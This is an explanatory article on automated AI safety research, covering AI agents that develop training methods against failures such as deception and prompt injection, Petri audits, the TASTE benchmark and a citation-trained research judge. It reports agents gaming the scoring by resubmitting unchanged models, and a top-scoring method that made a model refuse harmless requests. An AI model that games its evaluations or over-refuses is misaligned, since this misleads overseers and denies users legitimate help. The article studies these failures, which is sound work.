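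But the people couldn't see any results or revise their proposals, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. The agents' lead also depends on how the human ideas are summarised. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while the average human proposal closed 20%. But the best agent method was only 20% better than the best human one, and both were based on training the model to give the same honest answer with or without pressure. The agents' main advantage may therefore have been the chance to test and revise, and Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

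The gains held up in several further tests. The top-scoring method for each failure improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues then used Petri, an auditing tool in which an AI model invents a scenario, talks to the model being tested and tries to bring out the bad behaviour. An AI judge scores the conversation. After one, three and five turns, the trained models behaved better than the untrained ones on almost every failure. The judge reads only these conversations, so research jargon can't influence it, though the tone of a model's replies conceivably could.

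The audits also hint that methods at the top of the agents' ranking may add little real safety over those in the middle. On deception, where a lower audit score is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the ranking scored 5.4, and the winning method scored 5.7. The difference between the two methods was within the margin of error. On prompt injection, the winner was slightly better than the middling method. This evidence is limited because Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of these two failures.

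Cheating was rarer than the April experience might suggest. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, and 26 of those resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. None became a reported result. The count excludes any cheating the monitor missed, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

In a trial closer to real development, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, Sonnet had used about 2,400 training examples to close 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent was optimising against the Petri audit that supplied these figures, so they are weaker evidence than the audits of the small models.

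### Popular methods under a neutral score

The August agents converged even more strongly than the April ones, and on methods the literature favoured. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that built on a well-known 2023 paper. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Each run had begun with AI agents writing a survey of earlier work for the others to read. Fashion can therefore influence which ideas agents test, even when it can't influence how those ideas are scored.

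The scores did correct some of these choices. On jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, the agents switched from one popular training method to another that performed better. But a method that nobody submits can't be scored. In two extra runs, Chen and colleagues accepted only proposals that an AI judge considered surprising. The resulting method for power seeking was much safer in the audit than the ordinary winner, while the one for sycophancy was worse. This suggests that, unprompted, the agents had been missing some unfashionable ideas that were better.

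Assigning different starting points didn't help this time. Chen and colleagues gave five agents five different human ideas for preventing jailbreaks, and the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods. The April agents had received vague directions, not finished proposals, and worked on a problem with a less established solution. Either difference might explain why the results differed, but no experiment has tested them separately.

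### Choosing what to measure

Measured scoring works for alignment research that has a known target and a quick test, such as finding a training method that makes a model less sycophantic. It can't yet guide work on failures that are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and it is slow for failures that appear only after an agent has worked for days. Benchmark results also don't establish what they imply about a future model.

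Even for a known failure, the choice of benchmark can determine what the agents find. Chen and colleagues had one team of agents work on a single prompt injection benchmark. The team's best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third. In a larger repeat with jailbreaks, each of three teams improved on its own benchmark but made almost no progress, on average, on the others.

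A metric can also leave out something important. In a week-long run on a larger model, the agents' highest-scoring submission earned 48 points for safety, but it produced a model that refused harmless requests too often. The best submission that passed every check earned 22. Chen and colleagues had expected this problem and measured unnecessary refusals from the start, so they rejected the 48-point submission. Without that check, they would have recorded a large gain in safety.

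A deeper limitation of PGR is that calculating it requires correct labels, which Burns and colleagues point out people won't have for tasks they can't evaluate. Researchers can therefore measure it only on substitute problems, and then have to judge how far the results carry over. Burns and colleagues caution that a future model might be much better at imitating its human supervisors' mistakes than today's models are at imitating a weak teacher's. Today's models were also trained on a great deal of human writing about the tasks in question, they note, which may make the models' knowledge unusually easy to draw out.

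Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually be used to train models to evaluate fuzzy research tasks, but people still couldn't directly check those models' evaluations of research that people can't grade themselves.

As Bowkis and colleagues argue, alignment can't be measured directly, so every metric is a proxy and choosing one is a fuzzy task. Popularity also influences that choice. Chen and colleagues, for example, selected their ten failures partly because they were widely studied. If developers ask an AI judge to choose the next metric, the judge will have to read proposals, and their topic and wording can again affect its decision.

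## TASTE: AI models judging AI safety proposals

Baig and colleagues built TASTE (The AI Safety Taste Evaluation) from 92 pairs of safety proposals and labeled each pair with the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, did best of the 19 models, agreeing with 60% of the labels. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with 77%.

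### Writing and rating the proposals

An AI model wrote the proposals, starting from human ideas. Baig and colleagues took 93 proposals that full-time researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the AI Security Institute had pitched to Anthropic's four-month research fellowship. From each one, Claude Opus 4.6 inferred a question that might have prompted it. One question was what research would help when defences do well on prompt injection benchmarks but fail against new attacks in real use. Baig and colleagues discarded weak questions and added some of their own, ending up with 45.

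Opus 4.6 then wrote 80 short proposals for each question. An AI grader cut these to 20, and a Claude agent picked three, with people commenting on how varied the proposals were. The agent favoured proposals that resembled the 93 human ones, because Baig and colleagues had found that resemblance was a useful sign of quality. Finally, the model expanded and compressed each of the 135 remaining proposals ten times, and an AI judge chose the best version.

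Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience rated the proposals. They came from MATS, a research training program, and Constellation, an independent research centre. For each question, four of them rated the three proposals from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (the level of a full-time alignment researcher) and described their confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements, and everyone could revise their scores. Since the two pairs didn't discuss the proposals with each other, Baig and colleagues could check one pair's preferences against the other's.

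### How often the researchers agreed

Before the discussions, when one researcher preferred a proposal, a researcher from the other pair shared that preference 53% of the time, little better than chance.

| Confidence of the first researcher | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

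Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, and confidence alone raised it only a little. Agreement reached 68% only for preferences that researchers held strongly after talking to a colleague. That figure is based on 58 comparisons and has a margin of error of about plus or minus 12 points, so the rise from 59% to 68% among confident preferences could easily be chance. The rise does have some support, since for all seven researchers who held any strong preferences after discussion, agreement on those preferences was higher than on their original ones, although a few of them contributed only two or three comparisons.

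Discussion appears to do more than average two opinions. When Baig and colleagues averaged the partners' original scores, agreement was only 57%. The discussion transcripts suggest a reason. Fable 5 sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause, and in 17% of them one researcher had misread the proposal. Discussion can correct that error, while averaging only halves its effect. In another 6%, both researchers found the text confusing, and in 9% one of them didn't know about relevant earlier work.

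Other disagreements were more substantial. In 23% of cases the researchers made different factual predictions, such as whether a technique would carry over to new situations. In 21% they weighted importance, tractability (how feasible the project is) and novelty differently. Only 5% were about how well a proposal had to answer the question, and the rest had other causes. In one exchange about whether jailbreaks leave detectable traces in a model, one researcher wanted to start with the simplest direct check. The other thought this merely did what the question asked and preferred a less obvious idea. Their rankings barely changed after the discussion.

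### The 92 pairs and the human estimate

For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs on which one researcher had strong confidence after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. For proposals that answered the same question, requiring this larger gap raised agreement from 68% to 83%, though on just 18 comparisons. These criteria left 166 pairs, but a single proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they limited each proposal to ten appearances. This cut the benchmark to 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. In 74 of these pairs, the proposals answer different questions.

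Human performance was hard to measure on those 74 pairs because often no second researcher had scored both proposals. Baig and colleagues instead took one score for each proposal from researchers who hadn't discussed it with the researcher who labelled the pair. For example, if the labeller gave proposal A a 4 and proposal B a 2, while a second researcher gave A a 3 and a third gave B a 2, the other researchers' scores also favour A and count as agreement. Excluding ties, these scores agreed with the labels 77% of the time on 85 pairs.

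Other reasonable choices of which pairs to include would have changed the estimate. Baig and colleagues found 83% agreement on the 50 pairs that another researcher had scored in full. When they removed surplus pairs at random to enforce the limit of ten, the estimate ranged from 70% to 82%. It was also about 70% on the 52 pairs that included none of the four most repeated proposals.

An AI judge could in principle beat 77%. Suppose that a label and another researcher's preference are each right with probability *p*, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

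agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If agreement is 0.77, *p* is about 0.87, so a perfect judge would match roughly 87% of the labels. But the calculation fails if the researchers make the same mistakes. If they all overrated proposals on one popular topic, they would agree more often even though their labels would be less accurate.

In a forum discussion of TASTE, one reader works out that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and points out that the models couldn't search the web. Another objects to the conclusion that models do worse than researchers, because the researchers agreed more often than chance only after talking to a colleague, and the models had no such discussion. Baig and colleagues reply that a capable reasoning model should benefit more from extra thinking time than from a staged discussion, but they accept that it would be more precise to say models did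 worse than pairs of researchers who had discussed the proposals.

### Nineteen scores close to chance

In the main test, each model received the researchers' scoring instructions and predicted which proposal a particular anonymous researcher had scored higher. Baig and colleagues averaged each model's answers over both orders of the proposals and over prompts with and without the motivating questions. The table gives nine of the 19 scores.

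| Model | Developer | Agreement with the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 59% |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 58% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google | 56% |
| Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 56% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 55% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 41% |

On 92 independent pairs, the standard error of a guesser's score is

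√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 92) ≈ 0.052

or 5.2 percentage points. About 95% of guessers would therefore score between 40% and 60%. Fable 5's score corresponds to 55 correct pairs, nine more than the 46 that a guesser would get on average. One guesser in 26 or so would do at least as well. But Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and among 19 independent guessers there is about an even chance that at least one would reach 60%.

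Together, the scores look a lot like guessing. The 19 models averaged 52%, with a standard deviation of 5.1 points, almost exactly what chance would produce. The order of the models in the table therefore means very little. Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, finished above Opus 5, but its score dropped to 40% without the pairs that contained the four most repeated proposals. Each of those four appears in ten pairs, so misjudging one can lower a model's score by many points, and the true margin of error is wider than the formula gives.

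Fable 5 probably had some real ability. Its score rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at maximum effort, and from 46% to 58% when it had to score proposals one at a time. No other model improved in both formats. On the 74 pairs of proposals written for different questions, it scored 69% when shown the questions. Random guessing would score that high less than once in a thousand tries, but this is one of many subsets that Baig and colleagues examined, and Fable 5 scored only 61% on the same pairs with the questions hidden.

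The human estimate has a margin of error of about nine points, but the 17-point gap between the researchers and Fable 5 is still probably real. The gap between the researchers and a typical model is larger.

A model can predict a researcher's taste without having good taste itself. It might, for example, expect a researcher to like a fashionable topic that it doesn't favour. So Baig and colleagues also asked the models for their own judgement. Fable 5 scored 60% again, while Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62% and Sonnet 5 fell from 52% to 46%. With so few pairs, these changes may be mostly noise.

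### Order, fit to the question and shallow rules

The order in which the proposals appeared affected some models' judgements. Swapping the order moved Fable 5's stated probabilities by an average of 4 points, no more than asking the same question twice did. For Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, the swap moved them by 25 points, compared with 16 for repeating the question. Models that were more sensitive to order tended to agree less with the researchers (a correlation of −0.46), even though averaging over both orders had cancelled any steady preference for one position. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), another test of research judgement, uses a stricter rule. It gives credit only if a model answers correctly in both orders, so a model that always picks the first item scores zero.

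The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question. Under the scoring instructions, they were supposed to concentrate on the content of the ideas, because all the proposals answered well enough. Yet when both proposals in a pair had been written for the same question, 42% of the models' explanations rested mainly on how well the proposals answered it, compared with 5% when the questions were different.

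Baig and colleagues then hid the question from the models. On the 18 pairs that shared a question, the average accuracy of five leading models rose by 17 points, from a little over 29% to just under 47%. Eighteen pairs is a very small sample, and 17 points is only about three pairs per model, but 16 of the 19 models improved. Hiding the question brought the five models up only to about chance, so it removed a misleading cue but didn't show that they could judge the proposals. One researcher's complaint that a proposal merely did what the question asked may help explain why the cue was misleading, since a proposal that follows the question closely can be unoriginal.

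When Baig and colleagues added the researchers' scores and comments on other proposals to the prompt, Kimi K3 rose from 59% to 66%, while Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41%. The models' explanations suggest that they were looking for simple rules about each researcher, though a model may not accurately report what determined its answer. In one explanation, the model describes a researcher who marks down projects that rely heavily on synthetic data and rewards security measurements on real software, then chooses the proposal that fits this profile. Such a rule may predict a score fairly well, but it has nothing to do with whether the study would work. An evaluator that learned which techniques a whole field likes would have the same fault on a larger scale.

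### Novelty that the models noticed but didn't reward

An appendix to the TASTE paper comes closer to the subject of fashion. Baig and colleagues showed five models each pair again and asked which proposal was more important, which was more tractable and which was newer relative to the existing literature. They then calculated how strongly these ratings correlated with the model's own earlier preferences and with the researchers' labels. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match, 0 means no linear relationship, and −1 means a perfect match in the opposite direction. Averaged over the five models, the results were:

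| What the model rated | Correlation with the model's own preferences | Correlation with the researchers' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | 0.72 | 0.13 |
| Tractability | −0.36 | −0.38 |
| Novelty | −0.02 | 0.40 |

The models mostly chose the proposal they considered more important, but their importance ratings were a poor predictor of the researchers' choices. Their novelty ratings predicted those choices much better, but had almost no connection with the models' own choices. The models could apparently tell which idea was newer but gave no credit for it. Both the models and the researchers tended to prefer proposals that the models considered less feasible, perhaps because those were more ambitious.

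If the novelty ratings roughly follow a bell curve on either side of the label, a correlation of 0.40 means that always choosing the proposal rated more novel would match about 67% of the labels, more than Fable 5 did with its full reasoning. This rule would need to be tested on fresh pairs, because it was derived from these labels. With 92 pairs, the correlation could also be off by nearly 0.2. Still, all five models' novelty ratings correlated with the labels at between 0.36 and 0.51.

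This pattern could produce a bias toward crowded topics. If many people consider a topic important and write similar proposals about it, a judge that looks for importance and ignores novelty would keep approving them. TASTE doesn't test whether this happens. The researchers had instructions to penalise ideas that added nothing to well-known public papers, so some of their preference for novelty may come from the instructions. But the models had the same instructions in the main test and don't seem to have acted on them.

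### Why TASTE can't measure fashion bias

TASTE never changes a proposal's fashionable features while keeping its content the same. Its proposals also vary less in style than real ones would, because they all came from one model and followed one format. The prompts told that model not to be "salesy" or "buzzwordy", and to avoid words such as "systematic" and "taxonomy" that make text sound machine-written. This is sensible in a test of judgement about content, but a judge that strongly favours jargon could get the same score as one that doesn't favour it at all.

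The topics are narrow too. All 93 original ideas were about controlling untrusted AI systems, deliberately building models with alignment failures in order to study them, or supervising very capable models. Selecting proposals because they resembled those ideas kept the benchmark close to what three organisations already wanted to work on. Baig and colleagues acknowledge that this made the proposals less novel.

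Only six of the ten researchers supplied labels. One supplied 38 of the 92 and another supplied 27. The scoring instructions described a top proposal as one that would make a good post on Anthropic's alignment blog. If this community has its own fashions, a model could score well by learning them, like Judge A in the invented expert-panel example.

Nobody carried out any of the proposals, so a label records only which project looked better on paper. An experiment might have settled researchers' disagreements about whether a technique would generalise, but TASTE counts the confident researcher as correct regardless of what the experiment would have shown.

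### Newer models, judged by results

Developers have since released stronger models, and two studies from October 2026 tested some of them on research judgement by running the experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight AI research problems with measurable results. The model under test designed each experiment and interpreted the outcome, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran all the code, so programming skill mattered less. To reach the same score, the best human expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing time as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

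This result is much better than any on TASTE, but the task is different. The models on TasteVal got quick feedback and could correct a bad guess with the next experiment. They also didn't have to decide which problem was worth solving. TASTE gives no feedback, and the two proposals in a pair often address different problems.

The other study did require models to choose. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, gave six models, including Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, seven new papers on language processing. The models proposed five small experiments for each paper and ranked them. A separate agent attempted every experiment, and three AI auditors judged the results. A model's first choice was the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would be, but Kanke found no evidence that it was a better choice than the experiment the model had proposed first.

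The proposals were also fairly predictable. Of the 415 experiments, 44% matched an item on lists of obvious follow-ups that models had written from the paper alone. For one paper, the four larger models each worked once alone and once as a team, and they wrote down the same check first all eight times. Running the experiments made the evaluation more informative than a vote on proposals, but AI auditors still decided which results were valuable. Two of the three auditors were also among the models being tested.

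### Rating arguments when there is no result

In conceptual research there may be no experiment to run. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) try to test AI judges on such research by asking how good an argument is rather than whether its conclusion is true. Few people expect to settle whether utilitarianism is correct, but its supporters and opponents can agree that an objection about infinite amounts of happiness has little force against someone who defends the theory only for finite cases.

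The version they describe contains 951 objections to short position texts on AI safety, decision theory, ethics and other subjects. Experts gave each objection an overall score and also scored it from 0 to 1 on several criteria, including whether it attacks something central, how strongly it does so, whether its claims are correct and how clear it is.

One of the positions is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and it concludes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. The second premise hides a moral claim, since calling all her beliefs true endorses her moral ones. One objection wrongly faults the first premise for containing an "ought", when that premise only reports what she believes. Three experts gave this objection 0.05 or less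 overall, although they all gave it full marks for clarity and for attacking the central point. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and praised its precision. Cooper and colleagues consider this a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches the wrong conclusion without thinking much.

Cooper and colleagues compare models on pairs of objections to the same position. If the experts scored the objections 0.9 and 0.2 and the model rates the weaker one higher, its loss is 0.7. A tie gives half that loss, and the right order gives none. Mistakes about nearly equal objections therefore add little to the loss. GPT-5, the best model at the time of the experiments in 2025, had an average loss of 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random answers. More capable models generally did better, which wasn't true on TASTE, but extra reasoning made little difference. They suspect that models learn to reason mainly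 on mathematics and coding, and that the skill doesn't transfer well to this kind of question.

Experts agreed with one another more closely than GPT-5 agreed with them. On 209 objections that two experts had rated, the second expert's scores differed from the first's by an average of 0.139 on a combined measure, and GPT-5's differed by 0.208. In a separate trial, four to six people rated up to 52 objections and then discussed them for seven or eight hours, after which only three large disagreements remained. Most of the original disagreements had come from reading the text differently or from differing views about how much detail an objection needs. Raters could often agree that an objection was strong while disagreeing about its conclusion.

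TASTE started from much less agreement among safety researchers than Cooper and colleagues found among their raters of arguments. An argument is arguably easier to assess than a proposal, because more of what matters is on the page. But those raters were also a small group of collaborators, and Cooper and colleagues accept that others might have disagreed more.

The dataset's AI-written objections are disproportionately weak, while the team's long objections are almost always strong. This is a problem for any test of style, because a judge could do well by recognising who wrote an objection. Cooper and colleagues suspect that this wouldn't be very difficult. The experts didn't see the source of the objections they rated, but they could often tell when a language model had written one.

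### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

A larger version of the dataset, with 1,461 arguments against 560 positions, makes up most of an index that Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, published with Anthropic in August. The index combines three tests:

| Test | Weight | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| LMCA (the rated arguments) | 60% | Scores arguments, which are compared with experts' scores |
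| ACCoRD | 20% | States probabilities and preferences that should be logically consistent |
| DTBench | 20% | Answers 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory |

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI benchmarks, explains that the LMCA score is the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Because the experts' ratings are noisy, Cooper and colleagues think that an ideal judge would score about 85. With perfect scores on the other two tests, the highest realistic result on the whole index is

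0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

On 10 August 2026, Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1 points. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024. DTBench had almost no room left for higher scores by then, as Fable 5 answered 98% of its questions correctly. Epoch AI puts random guessing at 40%.

Opus 5 thus led the index in the same month that it scored 51% on TASTE. Its skill at judging arguments may not extend to choosing research projects, but the TASTE score is too noisy to show this, especially since Opus 5 scored 62% on TASTE when it gave its own judgement.

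ACCoRD is the only one of these tests that doesn't need an expert to decide which answer is right. For example, one copy of a model might estimate the probability of a claim, while another copy estimates the probability that this claim and a second one are both true. The second probability can't be higher than the first, so if it is, the model has made a mistake whether or not the claims are true. Cooper and colleagues include 567 such checks in the index. They can expose confused reasoning even on questions where all the experts share a mistaken view, but a model that consistently overrated fashionable ideas could still pass every one.

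## A judge trained to predict citations

Expert labels take a long time to collect, and Baig and colleagues had only 92 pairs, but citation counts already exist for millions of papers. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li et al., 2026) uses these counts to label 720,341 pairs of papers and trains a language model, Scientific Judge, to predict which paper in a pair has more citations. The paper then uses a version of this judge as the reward model for a second model, Scientific Thinker, which proposes research ideas.

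### Training and testing the judge

The pairs came from 2.1 million papers posted to arXiv by the end of 2024. Tong and colleagues matched papers by subfield and date, so the judge couldn't succeed just by learning that older papers and papers in bigger fields collect more citations. The papers' citation counts had to differ by at least eight and by at least 30% of the higher count. A paper with 20 citations could be paired with one that had 12, but not one that had 15. Physics supplied 83% of the pairs and computer science about 10%.

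The judge reads two titles, abstracts and dates, writes out its reasoning and picks a paper. In training it answers each question eight times, and each answer earns a reward:

r = 1 if the chosen paper has more citations, and 0 if it doesn't

Training then raises the probability of answers that scored above the group's average. If three of the eight are right, those three become more likely and the other five less likely. The reward depends only on the final choice, so a shallow reason that leads to the right paper gets the same reward as a deep one.

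The main test used 1,000 new pairs with wider gaps, where the citation counts differed by at least 32 and by at least half the higher count. The judge saw each pair in both orders and had to pick the right paper both times, so random guessing would score 25%. One small model scored 5% before training, presumably because it mostly chose by position. Training raised its score to 62%, but much of that gain may have come from learning to ignore the order.

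The best judge, built on a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, did well on several kinds of test:

| What the judge had to predict | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, main test | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations of papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Citations of biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Review scores at the ICLR conference | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
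| Online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

GPT-5.4 Thinking, an OpenAI model without this training, scored 81.6% on the main test. The difference is 11 pairs in 1,000, which could easily be chance. On computer science papers, GPT-5.4 was ahead by 87.5% to 83.5%. General-purpose models can evidently predict citations well without special training, and an AI judge could use that ability even when asked about quality.

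The result for 2025 papers is good evidence that the judge hadn't simply memorised citation counts. On 194 pairs from the last four months of that year, after the underlying model was released, accuracy still rose from 69.6% to 81.4%. Some of what the judge learned also carries over between fields. A version trained only on computer science improved from 64.4% to 70.9% on physics and from 79.9% to 83.3% on mathematics. Tong and colleagues conclude that the disciplines have shared patterns of scientific value, but shared patterns of popularity could produce the same result.

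The last two rows of the table support different conclusions about what the judge learned. Conference reviewers read the whole paper, so agreement with them is some evidence that the judge recognises good work. But the pairs were easy, matching papers from the top tenth of each year's scores with papers from the bottom tenth, with a median gap of 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. The online attention scores come from Altmetric, which tracks mentions in places such as social media, news and blogs. Tong and colleagues note that these scores measure attention, not quality. Training on citations made the judge better at predicting these scores, as one would expect if it had partly learned to recognise what people talk about.

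### What the controls rule out

Tong and colleagues tested whether the judge had only learned to spot famous researchers or popular subjects. It never sees the authors' names, but an abstract can reveal a well-known laboratory. They built 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer science professor and came from the same subfield and three-month period. For another 245 pairs, they used a model to convert each title and abstract into a list of numbers, then matched papers with similar lists. Training still improved accuracy on these pairs by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points across both sizes of Qwen3 judge.

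This rules out the simplest explanations. The improvement can't come entirely from favouring prestigious authors, earlier papers or broad topics such as language models.

The controls don't rule out narrower kinds of fashion. Two papers can be similar overall even if only one uses a technique that is popular that year. Neither control matches papers on wording or presentation, so the two invented abstracts about monitoring coding agents, one plain and one full of jargon, could probably form a pair in either set. The controls also measure only what training added, so they would miss any preference for fashionable work that the untrained model may already have had. Most importantly, nobody checked whether the papers the judge preferred were sounder.

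### Topic, momentum and brand power

The paper prints selected examples of the judge's reasoning. They may not reveal what determined its answers, but they show which arguments led to a reward.

In one case the judge compared a reinforcement learning algorithm for language models with a method for generating training instructions. It preferred the algorithm, partly because such research is "currently a very active area" and partly because the algorithm had contributed to a well-known family of models. Under the heading "Citation Momentum", it also cited the algorithm paper's one-week head start. It gave a better reason too, that training algorithms tend to stay in use while methods of preparing data change quickly.

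Another pair consisted of a report on the language model Kimi k1.5 and a paper with computer-checked proofs about a way of training neural networks to follow logical rules. The judge described the proofs as "rigorous and valuable" but predicted that a niche topic would attract less attention. It was right about the citations, and Tong and colleagues commend it for not "overvaluing technical rigor in a niche subfield". In a comparison of Google's report on Gemini 2.5 with a tool for extracting information from documents, the judge called the tool a strong contribution but chose Gemini, partly for its "brand power".

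The judge was asked about citations, and these are sensible answers. Treating them as judgements of quality causes problems, though some of the reasons would also support such a judgement. In particle physics, for example, the judge chose a method for identifying heavy particles because many later analyses had used it.

In one of its mistakes, the judge preferred a paper with a new benchmark and a new method to an overview of YOLOv11, a version of a popular image recognition system, although the overview had more citations. In training, the judge would have received no reward for this choice and would have been rewarded for giving the popular name more weight.

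*TastyBench* suggests how much models may depend on such cues. It started with 200 papers from early 2024 and kept the 38 that proposed reinforcement learning algorithms for improving mathematics, coding and reasoning, so every paper was on the same popular topic. It measured each paper's citation velocity as the slope of a straight line fitted to its citations over time. Models read a paragraph describing each paper's technical approach, without results, and picked the better of two projects. *TastyBench* used these choices to rank the papers and compared that ranking with the ranking by citation velocity.

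Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly. It made little difference whether the prompt asked which project to pursue or which had gained citations faster, and longer technical summaries didn't help much. When Gemini 2.5 Pro read the full introduction and methods, which often discuss results, the correlation between the two rankings rose to 0.525.

The models that Tong and colleagues tested could see titles, product names and claimed results, which may explain why they did so much better. But the two tests differ in other ways. *TastyBench* is tiny, compares papers with similar citation counts as well as very different ones, and has no human scores.

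### Citations as a community verdict

Tong and colleagues have a philosophical argument for using citations. David Hume held that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges, and Immanuel Kant described taste as a shared sense that takes account of how others might judge. In science, the argument goes, researchers deliver such a verdict by reusing and extending one another's work, and citations record it. The impact of a paper *p* is then the total number of citations it can expect:

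I(p) = E[c₁(p)] + E[c₂(p)] + E[c₃(p)] + …

Here c₁ is the number of new citations a paper receives in the first year after publication, c₂ the number in the second, and so on. Under this definition, scientific taste includes the ability to tell which of two papers has the higher I(p).

A citation count combines the views of many people, some of whom have tried the work themselves, so it is a reasonable guide to how useful a tool or method is. It is a weaker guide to whether a finding is true, because people can cite a finding without checking it. The available counts also omit future citations. For the 2025 papers, Tong and colleagues used counts from July 2026, when the papers were about 7 to 19 months old, and early citations may favour whatever is popular at the time. They acknowledge that some important papers gain citations late.

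Replication studies can test whether citations track soundness. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) looked at 80 papers in psychology, economics and the general journals *Nature* and *Science* whose experiments other teams had repeated. The papers that failed to replicate had 153 more citations on average than those that succeeded, or about 16 more a year. The gap persisted after the failures became public, and only 12% of later citations to the failed papers mentioned that they had not replicated.

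Experts could have warned readers about many of these papers. Before the replications, researchers bet on the outcomes in prediction markets, and the papers they doubted had more citations. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that journals may apply lower standards to interesting results, although they couldn't test this. A commenter on a blog post by the statistician Gelman (2024), also titled *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, offers a simpler explanation. Surprising results are more likely to be flukes and attract more readers, so the pattern could arise even if reviewers treated every paper alike.

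Gelman criticises the press release for turning a difference of 153 citations into "153 times more". The reader Carol Ting raised the more serious objection that a single replication can't divide papers cleanly into sound and unsound. Whether a replication counts as a success also depends heavily on the criterion. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), thirteen ways of assessing replications gave success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%.

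The claim that unsound papers get more citations also depends on which papers one includes. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy report that the gap is small and not statistically significant in the psychology project alone. *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators* (Dougherty and Horne, 2022) used a far larger sample of 45,144 articles from the behavioural and brain sciences. Articles with at least one statistical error that changed whether a result counted as significant averaged 52 citations, compared with 47 for the rest. After adjustments for the number of tests, the year and the field, citations had no relationship with the error rate. Citations also did not help predict the outcomes of 190 replication attempts.

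Researchers do adjust their citations to some extent when a paper's findings are challenged. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) compared the citations of 228 papers after they failed to replicate with each paper's earlier trend. Failure to replicate was associated with a 14% drop in citations, and the drop grew over time. In economics, *Is Economics Self-Correcting?* (Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer) found no such effect for critical comments in the *American Economic Review*, even when a comment identified substantive problems.

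These studies suggest that cit
counts are a very weak indicator of soundness, at least in psychology and economics. They don't reliably show that less sound papers are cited more. A perfect predictor of citations could therefore perform close to chance at identifying which of two studies is sound, while still being useful for finding work that many people will use. Machine learning may be different, because other researchers can often rerun the code, but none of these studies tested that.

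Newer benchmarks measure taste in similar ways. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) ranks papers in six disciplines by a weighted index calculated from bibliographic data, and its developers hope it will help automated systems choose research ideas. *SciImpact* (2026) at least keeps citations, awards, patents and media attention separate, so researchers can check whether a model predicts one kind of success better than another.

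### Training an idea generator on the judge

Scientific Thinker reads the title and abstract of a paper and proposes a follow-up study. There is no correct answer to compare with its proposal, so Tong and colleagues have it write eight proposals for the same paper and run a tournament. A smaller version of Scientific Judge, with 4 billion parameters, compares every pair and picks the one it expects to have more citations. Each proposal's reward is its win rate:

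reward = number of other proposals it beats ÷ 7

Comparing every pair of eight proposals takes 28 comparisons, and a proposal that beats five of its seven rivals earns 5/7, or about 0.71. The reward is purely relative, so the best of eight bad proposals can still earn the maximum.

To measure progress, Tong and colleagues had three other language models vote on which of two proposals would get more citations. The larger Thinker's proposals beat those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time. When they repeated the training with an ordinary Qwen3 model that had never learned from citations as the judge, the win rate was still 73.0%. So about three quarters of the improvement over an even split didn't require citation training.

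The test is rather circular because the voting models were given the same question that the reward model was trained on. The votes match real citation counts on 84.4% of the benchmark pairs, but those pairs consist of real papers, and nobody carried out the new proposals. Tong and colleagues accept that the votes may not fully reflect the proposals' potential.

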